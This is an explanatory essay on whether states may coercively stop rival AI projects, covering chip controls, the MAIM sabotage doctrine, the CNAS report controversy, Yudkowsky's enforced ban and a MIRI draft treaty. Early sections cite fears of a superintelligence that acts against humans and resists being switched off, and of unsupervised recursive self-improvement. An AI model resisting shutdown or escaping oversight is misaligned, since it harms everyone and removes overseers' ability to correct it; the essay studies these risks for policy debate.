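# Coercively stopping other people's AI development: restraint or imposed risk?

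## Ways of stopping another's AI project, and how they differ from holding back

Governments, think tanks and independent writers have proposed ways to stop other people from building dangerous artificial intelligence. The proposals range in severity from refusing to sell advanced computer chips, as the United States already does in part with China, to military strikes on data centres. Some supporters see these measures as caution, much like a country halting its own project. Critics reply that the measures impose a risk of war on people who never agreed to it, and deprive them of whatever good the stopped project would have done.

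Two hypothetical states, A and B, both fear a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A shuts down its own superintelligence project. B has no project, but it disables the computers of a rival that has one. These actions affect a nurse in Kenya, a country with no part in any of this, in different ways. A's shutdown may deprive her of something, perhaps a malaria vaccine that A's researchers would have found with the AI, and other projects still endanger her as before, but A adds no new danger. B's action might do more for her safety, because it stops a project that its owners meant to continue. But the rival may retaliate, and a war between two large powers could reach Kenya through food prices, interrupted medical supplies or nuclear fallout. She also loses whatever benefits the rival's project would have brought her.

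Nobody asked her about the rival's project either, which complicates the comparison. If superintelligence might kill everyone, the rival was already risking her life, and B can claim to have lowered the total danger she faces. Much of the disagreement is about whether lowering the total danger, if B did so, excuses the new danger B creates.

### The basic terms

A *abstains*, meaning that it halts or limits its own AI development while leaving others free to continue. B engages in *coercive stopping*, which means ending or slowing someone else's AI development against their will, by pressure, sabotage, threat or force. Similarly, a gardener abstains when he gives up burning leaves because the smoke bothers people, but he uses coercion when he turns his hose on his neighbour's fire.

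To *impose a risk* on people is to expose them to a chance of harm without their consent. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend imposes a risk on anyone who may be coming, even if the road turns out to be empty. Likewise, if B disables the rival's computers, B exposes the nurse to a chance of war, even if no war follows.

The vaccine she never gets is a *forgone benefit*, a good that people would have had if the stopped project had gone ahead. Both A and B leave her with forgone benefits, so these alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A chemist who abandons her own work on a drug and a chemist who burns down a colleague's laboratory may deprive patients of the same drug, but most people would still say that the second chemist committed a wrong that the first did not.

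Philosophers discuss a closely related intuition as the distinction between *doing and allowing* harm, or between bringing harm about and failing to prevent it. Someone who pushes a stranger into a canal does harm, while someone who walks past with a rope in hand as he drowns allows it. Many people judge the push to be worse even though the stranger dies either way, but some philosophers think they are mistaken. If A's halt leaves a more careless project in the lead, and that project ends in catastrophe, A has allowed the harm. If B's sabotage sets off a war, B has helped cause it, though the rival's leaders also had a choice.

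### Why anyone would want to stop a project

One reason is fear of losing control. A system far more capable than its makers, with aims they did not intend, might act against human interests and resist every attempt to switch it off, and it would then hardly matter who had built it.

The other reason is fear that one state will dominate the rest for good. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks) to the expectation that the first state to get there will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They regard the race as a serious danger to the United States and want to make the country resilient enough to ride out the transition. By contrast, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, as summarised in Delaney's *Crucial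 Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will attack its data centres or power supply to prevent it. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Companies make a version of the argument too. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published a scenario in which US policymakers fail to close the gaps in the limits on China's access to computing power. In it, Chinese firms overtake American ones, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, and the best models make large-scale automated repression possible. Anthropic competes with those Chinese firms, so it has a commercial as well as a political interest in closing the gaps.

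Someone who fears loss of control has to worry about every project, including the one at home, and so has reason both to abstain and to stop others. A government that fears only a rival's dominance has no reason to abstain, so it would stop its rival and keep building. The nurse in Kenya has as much to lose from an uncontrollable superintelligence as anyone in B, but she may care much less which of two distant powers becomes dominant.

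Both fears also concern something that has not happened yet, and the ethics of war distinguishes two kinds of force used in such cases. *Preemptive force* is used against an attack that is about to happen, such as shoving a man who is already throwing a punch. *Preventive force* is used against a danger that may arise later but is not imminent, such as breaking the arm of a man with a grudge because he has signed up for boxing lessons. The just-war criteria, the conditions that a resort to force must meet, are much harder to satisfy for preventive force. An attack on an unfinished AI project would normally be preventive, because no one comes to harm unless the project succeeds and then either its makers lose control of the system or its owners use it to subdue other countries.

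### The range of measures

In rising order of force, a state that wants to stop another's project has roughly these options:

1. It can refuse to sell the other side advanced chips, or the machines that make them.
2. It can press third countries to refuse as well, so that the other side cannot simply buy elsewhere.
3. It can impose economic sanctions, which cut companies or a whole country off from trade and finance well beyond the chip market.
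4. It can threaten to do harm if the project continues.
5. It can sabotage the project covertly, damaging it while concealing its own part.
6. It can mount an open cyberattack, disrupting the project's computers without hiding who is responsible.
7. It can strike the project's facilities with military force.

More forceful methods do not always do more harm. Broad sanctions can impoverish millions of people who have no connection to the project, while sabotage might shut down one building for a month and injure nobody. The boundary between holding back and coercion is also unclear. Refusing to sell to a project looks much like declining to help it, and there are reasonable arguments for classing it as either holding back or coercion.

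Refusal has the longest record of any measure in AI policy, but that record has not been steady. *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collects its experts' recent work on the subject. Two of them, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie, argue that controls on chips restrict what China can acquire today, whereas controls on chipmaking equipment would limit what it can produce for years. Meanwhile, President Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for a cut for the US government. A government can reverse a refusal whenever it changes its mind, which it cannot do after bombing a building.

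Even the mild measures affect people outside the dispute. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American efforts to slow Chinese companies' work on advanced models have also affected supply chains and other countries, with side effects that are hard to measure and getting worse. The Kenyan nurse might therefore notice a chip embargo, but it would not expose her to war as a strike could. A fair comparison of the measures has to consider both the size and the kind of burden they impose.

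### Why an AI project makes a target

All of these methods depend on the project being too big to fit in an office. The most capable AI systems need computing power that only very large, fixed installations supply. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described American data centres that hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and are reaching gigawatt scale, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Such a site draws as much power as a city, so it is hard to hide, and it cannot be moved. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on such clusters by America's biggest technology companies at some $670 billion, or about 2 percent of the country's GDP.

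The chips are a second weak point, because so few places can make them. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), most fabrication and packaging of AI chips happens in Taiwan. Demand has been growing fast. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, reports that training OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 graphics processors, and cites expert estimates that the number could reach the millions by 2030. CSIS concludes that the American controls on semiconductors are really about AI. Whoever can withhold the chips has some say over who trains the largest models.

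It is hard to judge how much say export controls give one country over another's AI development. Chan told the committee that a shortage of computing power constrains Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, but attributed the shortage to both the export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Some of the gap would exist even without the controls.

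A project is exposed to the milder measures through its supply chain and to the violent ones through its buildings. In *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Brookings expects data centres to draw more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

### The CNAS report and the dispute over it

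Proposals to attack AI projects had circulated for several years, mostly in essays, before a mainstream Washington institution asked the US government to rehearse deciding whether to carry out such an attack. On 27 August 2026 CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific security programme and a former national security staffer in the Obama administration. Stokes asks how the United States and China would compete if AGI were imminent or already existed, but does not forecast whether it will arrive.

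The published summary ends with nine recommendations to American policymakers. One is to run a scenario exercise on the circumstances in which Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI, and on the means it might use. Others are to keep American technology from aiding China's AI development, to open diplomatic channels with allies and China that cover AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. (Theft would leave the Chinese project running, so it is not coercive stopping, though newspapers have tended to mention the two together.)

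Exercises like this have precedents. At the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported in *Infinite Potential* on a series called "Day After AGI". Participants work through an imagined national crisis with someone playing the National Security Advisor. Taking part commits nobody to anything, and an exercise on when to intervene could well conclude that the answer is never. Still, officials mostly rehearse what they think they might one day do.

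Much of the rest of the summary weakens the case for force. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at an acceptable cost, and might fail. He doubts that AGI is the guiding aim of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley. He also allows that AGI's arrival may be "neither discrete nor observable". If so, a government hoping to strike at the last moment could not tell when that moment was. However, he includes large-scale loss of control among the five ways AGI could shift the balance of power, which an advocate of force could cite in support.

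The summary does not mention military strikes, but the press coverage a week later focused almost entirely on them. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published the story first, and The Star in Malaysia ran it as *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). The Chinese site Guancha retold it in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), whose title calls the proposal "reckless in the extreme". According to Guancha, Stokes told an online event on 3 September that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Guancha also says his report lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and "kinetic" options, including preventive strikes on data centres before China has AGI.

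Other outlets printed passages they attributed to the report. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

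At least one reader in an online forum looked for such quotations in the report, could not find them, and dismissed the coverage as propaganda. The quotations seem unlikely to have been invented. Wilkins prints sentences that the Hong Kong story lacks, so he probably had the full report, whereas the CNAS web page contains only the summary and introduction. Still, the exact words attributed to Stokes rest on press reports, and even taken at face value they are milder than some of the headlines. Asking agencies what they would need to know before a strike is a form of preparation, which goes further than describing sabotage as an option for a lagging state but is still some way short of advising a strike. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents the bombing as Stokes's advice. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese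 AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, likewise treats the strikes as a recommendation.

The report still drew sharp reactions. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers and, according to Guancha, called it extremely reckless to hit data centres over what someone might do with them in future. His objection is to preventive force in particular. Guancha conceded that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, but argued that raising the idea in public damages relations by itself. According to SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, a Taiwanese news report, Hu Xijin, a former chief editor in China's state media, threatened that China would answer an attack on its data centres with missiles against the American mainland.

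## The view that stopping a rival is self-defence

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, has made the fullest defence of sabotaging other countries' AI projects. In March 2025 he introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Six months later, after several critics had replied, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the case with a sharper moral argument. They argue that a state trying to build superintelligence alone is the aggressor, and that another state that breaks the aggressor's computers is defending itself.

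Much of what they write is a forecast of how great powers will react. That forecast could be true without making an attack right. But they also write that threatening sabotage can be "a proportionate and justifiable response", and this claim needs a separate argument.

### How MAIM would work

A state begins by watching its rivals' projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think this needs no new policy, since intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and military cyber units already prepare to disrupt it. The state then tells its rivals which activities it will not tolerate, and keeps talking to them as the technology changes. Its warnings can stay somewhat vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold.

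If a rival carries on regardless, the interventions get harsher. The original paper, as quoted in Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes them as "ranging from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical damage". A training run is the long computation that produces a model, so a saboteur who corrupts the data or makes chips fail intermittently could waste months of work without an explosion. Each step is meant to convey growing alarm and a willingness to go further.

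Verification comes last, when states would check where advanced chips are and let AI-assisted inspectors into their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would accept any of this without pressure, and they think a promise to halt means little unless others can detect and stop cheating. Sabotage is therefore supposed to keep the situation stable for some years, until inspection can partly replace it.

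The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. Under MAIM, however, a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone, instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack as a nuclear power does. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. They add that the victim need not know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of losing it is itself a deterrent.

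That last point is hard to reconcile with the idea of sending a message. If A's training run fails and its engineers blame the cooling system, A learns nothing about B's alarm. To send the message, B has to let A suspect that B was responsible, and then A has someone to retaliate against.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also ask why a state would halt its project under threat of sabotage, when it would lose the programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would help even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend money on protection that it would otherwise have spent on research, and it might choose less dangerous methods.

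### Why intelligence recursion is the proposed line

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers, each generation building the next. They distinguish it from research in which people use AI to help them. Critics had pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes a decisive lead seem unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could make a small lead decisive, and they quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. At a decade a year, a rival that starts six months late would be five years behind.

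Recursion also combines the two main fears. Few people would be checking what each generation of AI built into the next, so a state might lose control of its systems just as it pulled ahead of everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think that even the state's allies would have grounds for grave concern. Allies may not fear conquest, but they would be no more likely than enemies to survive an uncontrolled superintelligence.

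*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, gives seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the line that a rival must not cross. Nobody should be able to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, others must be able to see when someone crosses it, and the state making the threat must be able to say clearly where it is. MIRI illustrates the conditions with American policy on Taiwan, where the line is a large-scale Chinese attack and an invasion fleet would be easy to see.

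A recursion might be very easy to miss. A building draws the same electricity whether a person or an AI system approves the next experiment, and the human share of the work can shrink gradually. Recursion does better on clarity, since a diplomat could explain it in a sentence. As for the remaining condition, Hendrycks and Khoja call recursion the most plausible path to dominance, which leaves open the possibility that a state could reach dominance more slowly with people still in charge.

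They also disagree with another critic, David Abecassis, who thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They say most projections put it at months to years, and that if it proved too fast, states could agree on earlier lines with wider margins.

Drawing the line earlier would make the threat to intervene more practical but weaken the claim of self-defence. A huge, unsupervised fleet of AI systems designing its own successor is at least close to the danger, while a new data centre that might one day house such a fleet is several decisions away from it and may be running software for hospitals in the meantime.

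### Whether the bid is itself an attack

The moral argument in Hendrycks and Khoja's essay comes in pieces, which fit together roughly like this:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate or destroy the others.
2. The others cannot rely on its promise not to.
3. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, including its allies and its own citizens.
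4. A state that makes a bid for superintelligence is therefore already coercing the others, because it puts their survival at risk without their agreement.
5. States may use proportionate force against such coercion, so sabotaging the bid is self-defence.

The fourth premise is Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to Rehman and colleagues, who had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They call the pursuit of total dominance unilateral and coercive, and say that a state threatening sabotage is only trying to keep some balance of power.

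The reply is too quick, because most self-defence is coercive. A woman who twists a knife out of a mugger's hand acts coercively and unilaterally. So MAIM could be justified even if Rehman and colleagues are right that it is coercive and unilateral. But Hendrycks and Khoja need to show that the rival resembles the mugger, and that it is doing something worse than acquiring the means to cause harm.

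Coercion normally involves a demand backed by a threat. A government that trains a model in secret demands nothing, though it may be gaining the power to make demands later, which is more like buying a gun than pointing one. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had good reason to fear this, but it was not under attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that there may be no later chance to resist, because a state with superintelligence might undo nuclear deterrence altogether. If a kidnapper plans to kill his captive on Friday but leaves the door unlocked on Monday, hardly anyone would tell her to wait until Friday to fight her way out. This is a serious reason to doubt that a state must always wait until an attack is close. However, the kidnapper has already wronged his captive and she knows his plans, whereas B does not know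 what A's system will be able to do or what A would do with it.

The wording can hide this difference. Hendrycks and Khoja describe states that "preemptively" sabotage "imminent" threats. But the original paper's definition of MAIM, as quoted by Mazarr, calls the sabotage preventive, which is more accurate.

Some proponents of this view concede that few people today regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They note that Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may well be right, and a widely accepted norm would matter morally as well as politically, because a government that crossed a known line would have had fair warning. Until such a norm exists, though, a state that sabotages a project is enforcing a rule its rival has never accepted.

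### Would a lead bring dominance?

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states can live with most military inequalities. They think a lead in AI would be different because a state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers could keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. Effective missile defences, for example, would remove the nuclear threat that now protects weaker powers from stronger ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the gap to the one between the conquistadors and the Aztecs.

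Stokes argues for CNAS that a state would still have to turn AGI into usable power. This counts against the first premise up to a point, and it is a good reason not to panic about AI at roughly human level. But a superintelligence might do much of that work itself, designing both the weapons and the factories that make them. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to attacking a project on the verge of AGI than to attacking one on the verge of superintelligence.

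Mazarr doubts the premise even for superintelligence. He expects it to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with years of testing and manufacturing between a discovery and any practical advantage. In that case, no single moment would let one state take over. Fast recursive self-improvement would prove this forecast wrong, and neither side can show in advance that it is right.

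Nuclear weapons offer a more definite test. Delaney points out that a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks so that hackers cannot reach them. He also considers a more speculative attack, in which swarms of tiny drones block the missile launchers, and thinks it would probably miss some. Dozens of warheads might survive, and a government that expects to lose dozens of cities in retaliation is still constrained in what it can do.

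Dominance could also take a milder form. CNAS lists faster economic growth and influence over the world's information among the ways a state might gain power from AGI. If A became so rich that it could dictate the terms of trade, B would have a real grievance, but a much weaker justification for using force than if A could destroy it.

Some of the argument about MAIM concerns what governments will believe, which is a separate matter. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford writes that China is likely to think, "rightly or wrongly", that it would not flourish in a world under total American domination. Delaney assigns a probability of about 70 percent to the first step in his version of the argument, which depends on China coming to take the idea of a decisive AI advantage seriously. Such beliefs help predict an attack. A mistaken belief might partly excuse China for attacking,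 but it would not make the American project an act of aggression.

### Projects with no hostile aim

Suppose A wants superintelligence only to find a malaria vaccine. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would not trust American assurances of peaceful use, and they are surely right about Russia. But if B may act whenever it cannot trust A's assurances, then B may sabotage the vaccine project just as if A were planning a conquest.

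Hendrycks and Khoja sometimes write about pursuing total dominance through superintelligence and sometimes about simply building superintelligence. A is not pursuing dominance, so B has no case against it under the first wording. B does have a case under the second, but that wording makes A's medical research an "act of war", which is a strange description of it.

The danger that A will lose control of its AI gives B a stronger case. If a man keeps a tiger behind a low fence, his neighbours may have it taken away even if he wishes them well. Likewise, if A's project could kill everyone, B can object to it whatever A's motives are, and so can the nurse in Kenya. Their complaint is that A is reckless. That may justify stopping the project, but not treating A as an enemy in war, and the same complaint applies equally to any similar project in B.

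Distrust alone is a poor reason to use force, since hardly any powerful state can prove that it will never abuse its power. Inspections would give B better evidence. If A could open its data centres to inspectors but refused, B would have some reason for suspicion, though governments also have ordinary reasons to keep foreigners away from valuable secrets.

Hendrycks and Khoja go further. If a rival hardened its project against attack while ignoring demands for openness and negotiation, they would see "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Yet Mazarr recommends much the same precautions to the United States to preserve peace. He wants it to conceal, disperse and defend its AI facilities so that nobody gains by attacking them. A rival that hardens its project after hearing others discuss attacking it has not shown that it plans to attack anyone.

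### Who may attack whom

None of the five premises mentions a particular country. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes the case for MAIM to a general audience, predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would not "stand idly by" if an American monopoly were close. Mazarr reports that American officials and AI executives believe their country is ahead. If they are right, the argument makes American data centres the first targets.

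Proponents of MAIM accept this, as the word "mutual" implies. An American official therefore cannot consistently use their argument to defend a strike on a data centre in China and call a Chinese strike on one in Virginia an outrage. The comparison with Iran obscures this symmetry, because there a much stronger state is trying to stop a weaker one from getting a weapon that the stronger state already has and means to keep. MAIM would also allow the weaker state to try to stop the stronger one.

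The self-defence argument might also permit sabotage between allies. If the risk of losing control justifies self-defence, and that risk extends to allies, then France could have grounds to sabotage an American intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja say only that allies would be justifiably concerned, but their premises seem to support the stronger conclusion.

The claim of self-defence is weakest for a state that is itself trying to build superintelligence. According to Mazarr, one of the original strategy's three parts is competitiveness, or making sure that others do not reach superintelligence first. If two men in a locked room both reach for the only gun, each may knock the other's hand away. But neither can then pick up the gun and call that self-defence, because he would be doing what he had just claimed a right to prevent.

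By the same reasoning, a state that sabotages a rival's recursion ought to give up its own, or at least accept the limits and inspections it demands of the rival. Defenders of MAIM can consistently reply that states may compete freely over chips and ordinary AI systems as long as nobody starts a recursion. But Hendrycks and Khoja themselves report that most of the leading AI companies are planning for one, and the two executives they quote, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, both run American firms. B can make the full argument from self-defence because it has no project, but the United States cannot while its own companies are preparing to start a recursion.

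### Whether the conflict comes from the race or from MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race itself. Rehman and colleagues had warned that bad intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and Jason Ross Arnold had warned of hidden progress and sudden leaps. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these problems make war more likely, but think they would do so even if no one had proposed MAIM. Russia, for example, might turn to outright preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Clear red lines and small first steps would give it other options.

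They are at least partly right. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also expects the race to intensify amid the wider rivalry between the United States and China, and abandoning a doctrine would not end that rivalry. But Mazarr proposes an alternative to both MAIM and an unmanaged race, in which the two countries formally pledge not to preempt each other's progress. He admits that they trust each other too little for pledges to be enough, so he would add good intelligence, steady investment in AI and much stronger defences at home.

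He also finds that neither government yet thinks as MAIM predicts. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, as CNAS notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. If fear of a sudden takeover is not yet widespread, a doctrine built on that fear could help spread it. MAIM also gives every government reason to expect the first-mover advantage that Frelinger and Mueller think drives the race.

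Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger exists anyway, a state cannot excuse acting on it by predicting that it would. They write that if states are rational and do not cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable". An outside observer who says this is making a forecast, but the state that would do the escalating is stating its intent.

The existing danger can still count in B's favour. A forest ranger may set a controlled fire in dry woodland because a worse one is likely later. If it escapes and burns down houses, people will ask whether she reduced the danger, whether she had a safer method and whether she warned the residents. B should face similar questions. Suppose, using invented figures, that A's project carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and sabotage would cut this to 6 percent while adding a 3 percent chance of an equally terrible war. The total risk falls to about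 9 percent, which gives B some justification. If sabotage instead adds a 5 percent chance of war, it increases the total risk.

The excuse is weaker for a state that helped to create the danger. If B has spent years racing against A, it has given A a reason to hurry and cannot treat that haste as something it had no part in causing. A also has choices. In Wildeford's reconstruction of the MAIM argument, the United States would do better to give up some AI development than to fight China. A leader that refuses such a bargain shares responsibility for what follows, unlike the nurse in Kenya, who was never offered one.

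## The view that force is justified to enforce an agreed ban

Under MAIM, each state judges for itself when a rival has gone too far. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wants governments to first agree on a rule and then use force only against those who break it. In March 2023 he argued in TIME that large training runs must stop everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement began to build a big cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

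The sentence made Yudkowsky notorious. According to Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, he was asking people to fear a hypothetical disaster more than the nuclear war his proposals might cause. His fullest defence is the essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), which he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house.

### Force that people can see coming

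Yudkowsky begins with taxes. A state will eventually send armed men after someone who refuses to pay, but everyone knows this and can avoid it by paying, whereas nobody can learn a bandit's rules. He thinks good law makes force "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided" and confines it to a short list of known sources. He does not claim that this makes the force just. A lord who takes two thirds of a peasant's harvest every autumn is predictable, but Yudkowsky says in his favor only that the peasant can hand over the grain and stay alive.

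A ban on superintelligence would also have to apply everywhere. If only Iceland allowed the work, a data centre there could still produce a system that kills people in cities with no data centres. Yudkowsky would let customers decide whether to use a product that endangers only them, and let cities or countries make their own rules about harms to people nearby, such as cigarette smoke. He thinks products that can kill people on the other side of the planet are a matter for treaties.

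He rejects violence by individuals for the same reason. If an attacker ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed, and if a leading researcher died, someone else would make a different advance a few months later. Such attacks also frighten the public, who cannot tell where the next one will come from, and the movement loses their sympathy. One reader remarked that long arguments about why terrorism would not work unsettle people who expect to hear simply that it is wrong.

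The argument from futility also applies to many attacks by governments. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre while American companies carried on training, AI development would continue, just as it would after an attack by an individual. Yudkowsky wants force only to protect a ban that already works. His position therefore doesn't support the kind of strike that Stokes asked American agencies to consider, or sabotage between two states that are still racing to develop AI.

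### A data centre in North Korea

Yudkowsky's test case is North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs. In his scenario, North Korea steals chips and builds a data centre that no inspector can enter. The United States and China, which have both joined the ban, tell Pyongyang that they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it closes, and they do so if diplomacy fails.

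Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would answer with a nuclear weapon, because that would end badly for its rulers and they probably know it. But he would go ahead despite the risk. In notes he added to the TIME article he considered a harder case, in which Russia builds the cluster and is certain to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the allies believed that the cluster might wipe out humanity, he wrote, they would still not think it in their interest to let Russia proceed. He rules out using nuclear weapons first. (On a podcast earlier in 2023 he had imagined the United States and China agreeing to use them against an oversized Russian cluster, but he later took this back.)

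He spells out the threat because he thinks vague ones start wars. On one account of 1939, Hitler took Britain's polite diplomatic language to mean that it would not fight for Poland. According to *The Future of Preemption* (2005) in The American Interest, the Clinton administration plainly threatened to attack North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994. North Korea still tested its first bomb twelve years later.

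Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely the data centre is to kill everyone, and Yudkowsky does not give that probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the strike has a one in ten chance of provoking a nuclear attack that kills ten million people, or a million deaths on average. If the data centre has a one in a hundred chance of killing all eight billion people, leaving it alone means eighty million deaths on average, and the strike looks right. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the average falls to eighty thousand, and the strike is much the greater danger. A reader of the TIME article's forum version, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, made much the same point about the policy as a whole. He put the risk of ruin at roughly 1 percent, and thought that nearly everyone would call the proposals deranged at that figure and support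 them at 50 percent.

In the North Korean case, the relevant risk is the chance that one particular data centre would produce a superintelligence. Someone can be sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and still doubt that North Korea could build one with stolen chips. Yudkowsky would probably answer that other countries would follow, since he says the data centre would shatter the arrangement that protects all life on Earth. That fear is reasonable, but it means that the strike is partly meant to deter other countries, and that anyone killed near the site would die partly for that purpose.

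### The draft agreement

Yudkowsky refers readers to a draft treaty by MIRI's technical governance team for the details. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. They admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

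The proposed agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need the coalition's approval and have to accept monitoring. Below 10²², training would be unrestricted. The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 Chinese model, took about four times that many operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

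The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²² in four years, and the limits would no longer protect anyone.

They want every country to join, for much the same reason as Yudkowsky. If only the United States stopped, they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped as well, some third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would refuse to sell chips and chipmaking machines to states that stayed out. If any of those states worked towards superintelligence, the coalition would use diplomacy and economic sanctions before resorting to force.

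A state can leave the agreement, but it must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After it leaves, the remaining members may still attack it if they find evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

### What Article XII permits

The draft calls attacks of this kind *Protective Actions*, and Article XII sets out the rules for them in nine paragraphs. In substance they are these:

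1. Superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party. States have a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and the danger may come too fast for them to wait for it.
2. A party may act on "credible evidence" that any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to start. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", other steps come first, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
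3. The party may sabotage computers, seize chips, or use military force against AI hardware and the sites that directly support the work.
4. It must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
5. It may not use the danger as a pretext for taking land or resources, changing a government or pursuing wider military aims.
6. It must publish a statement, at the outset or as soon as security permits, that explains its purpose, names its targets and says on what conditions it will stop.
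7. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the work has ended, once the other side has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or once it decides for itself that the threat is over.
8. The other parties agree not to treat a measured action as aggression, and not to retaliate for it.
9. The Executive Council reviews every action. If it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can order more monitoring of the attacker, make it give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it.

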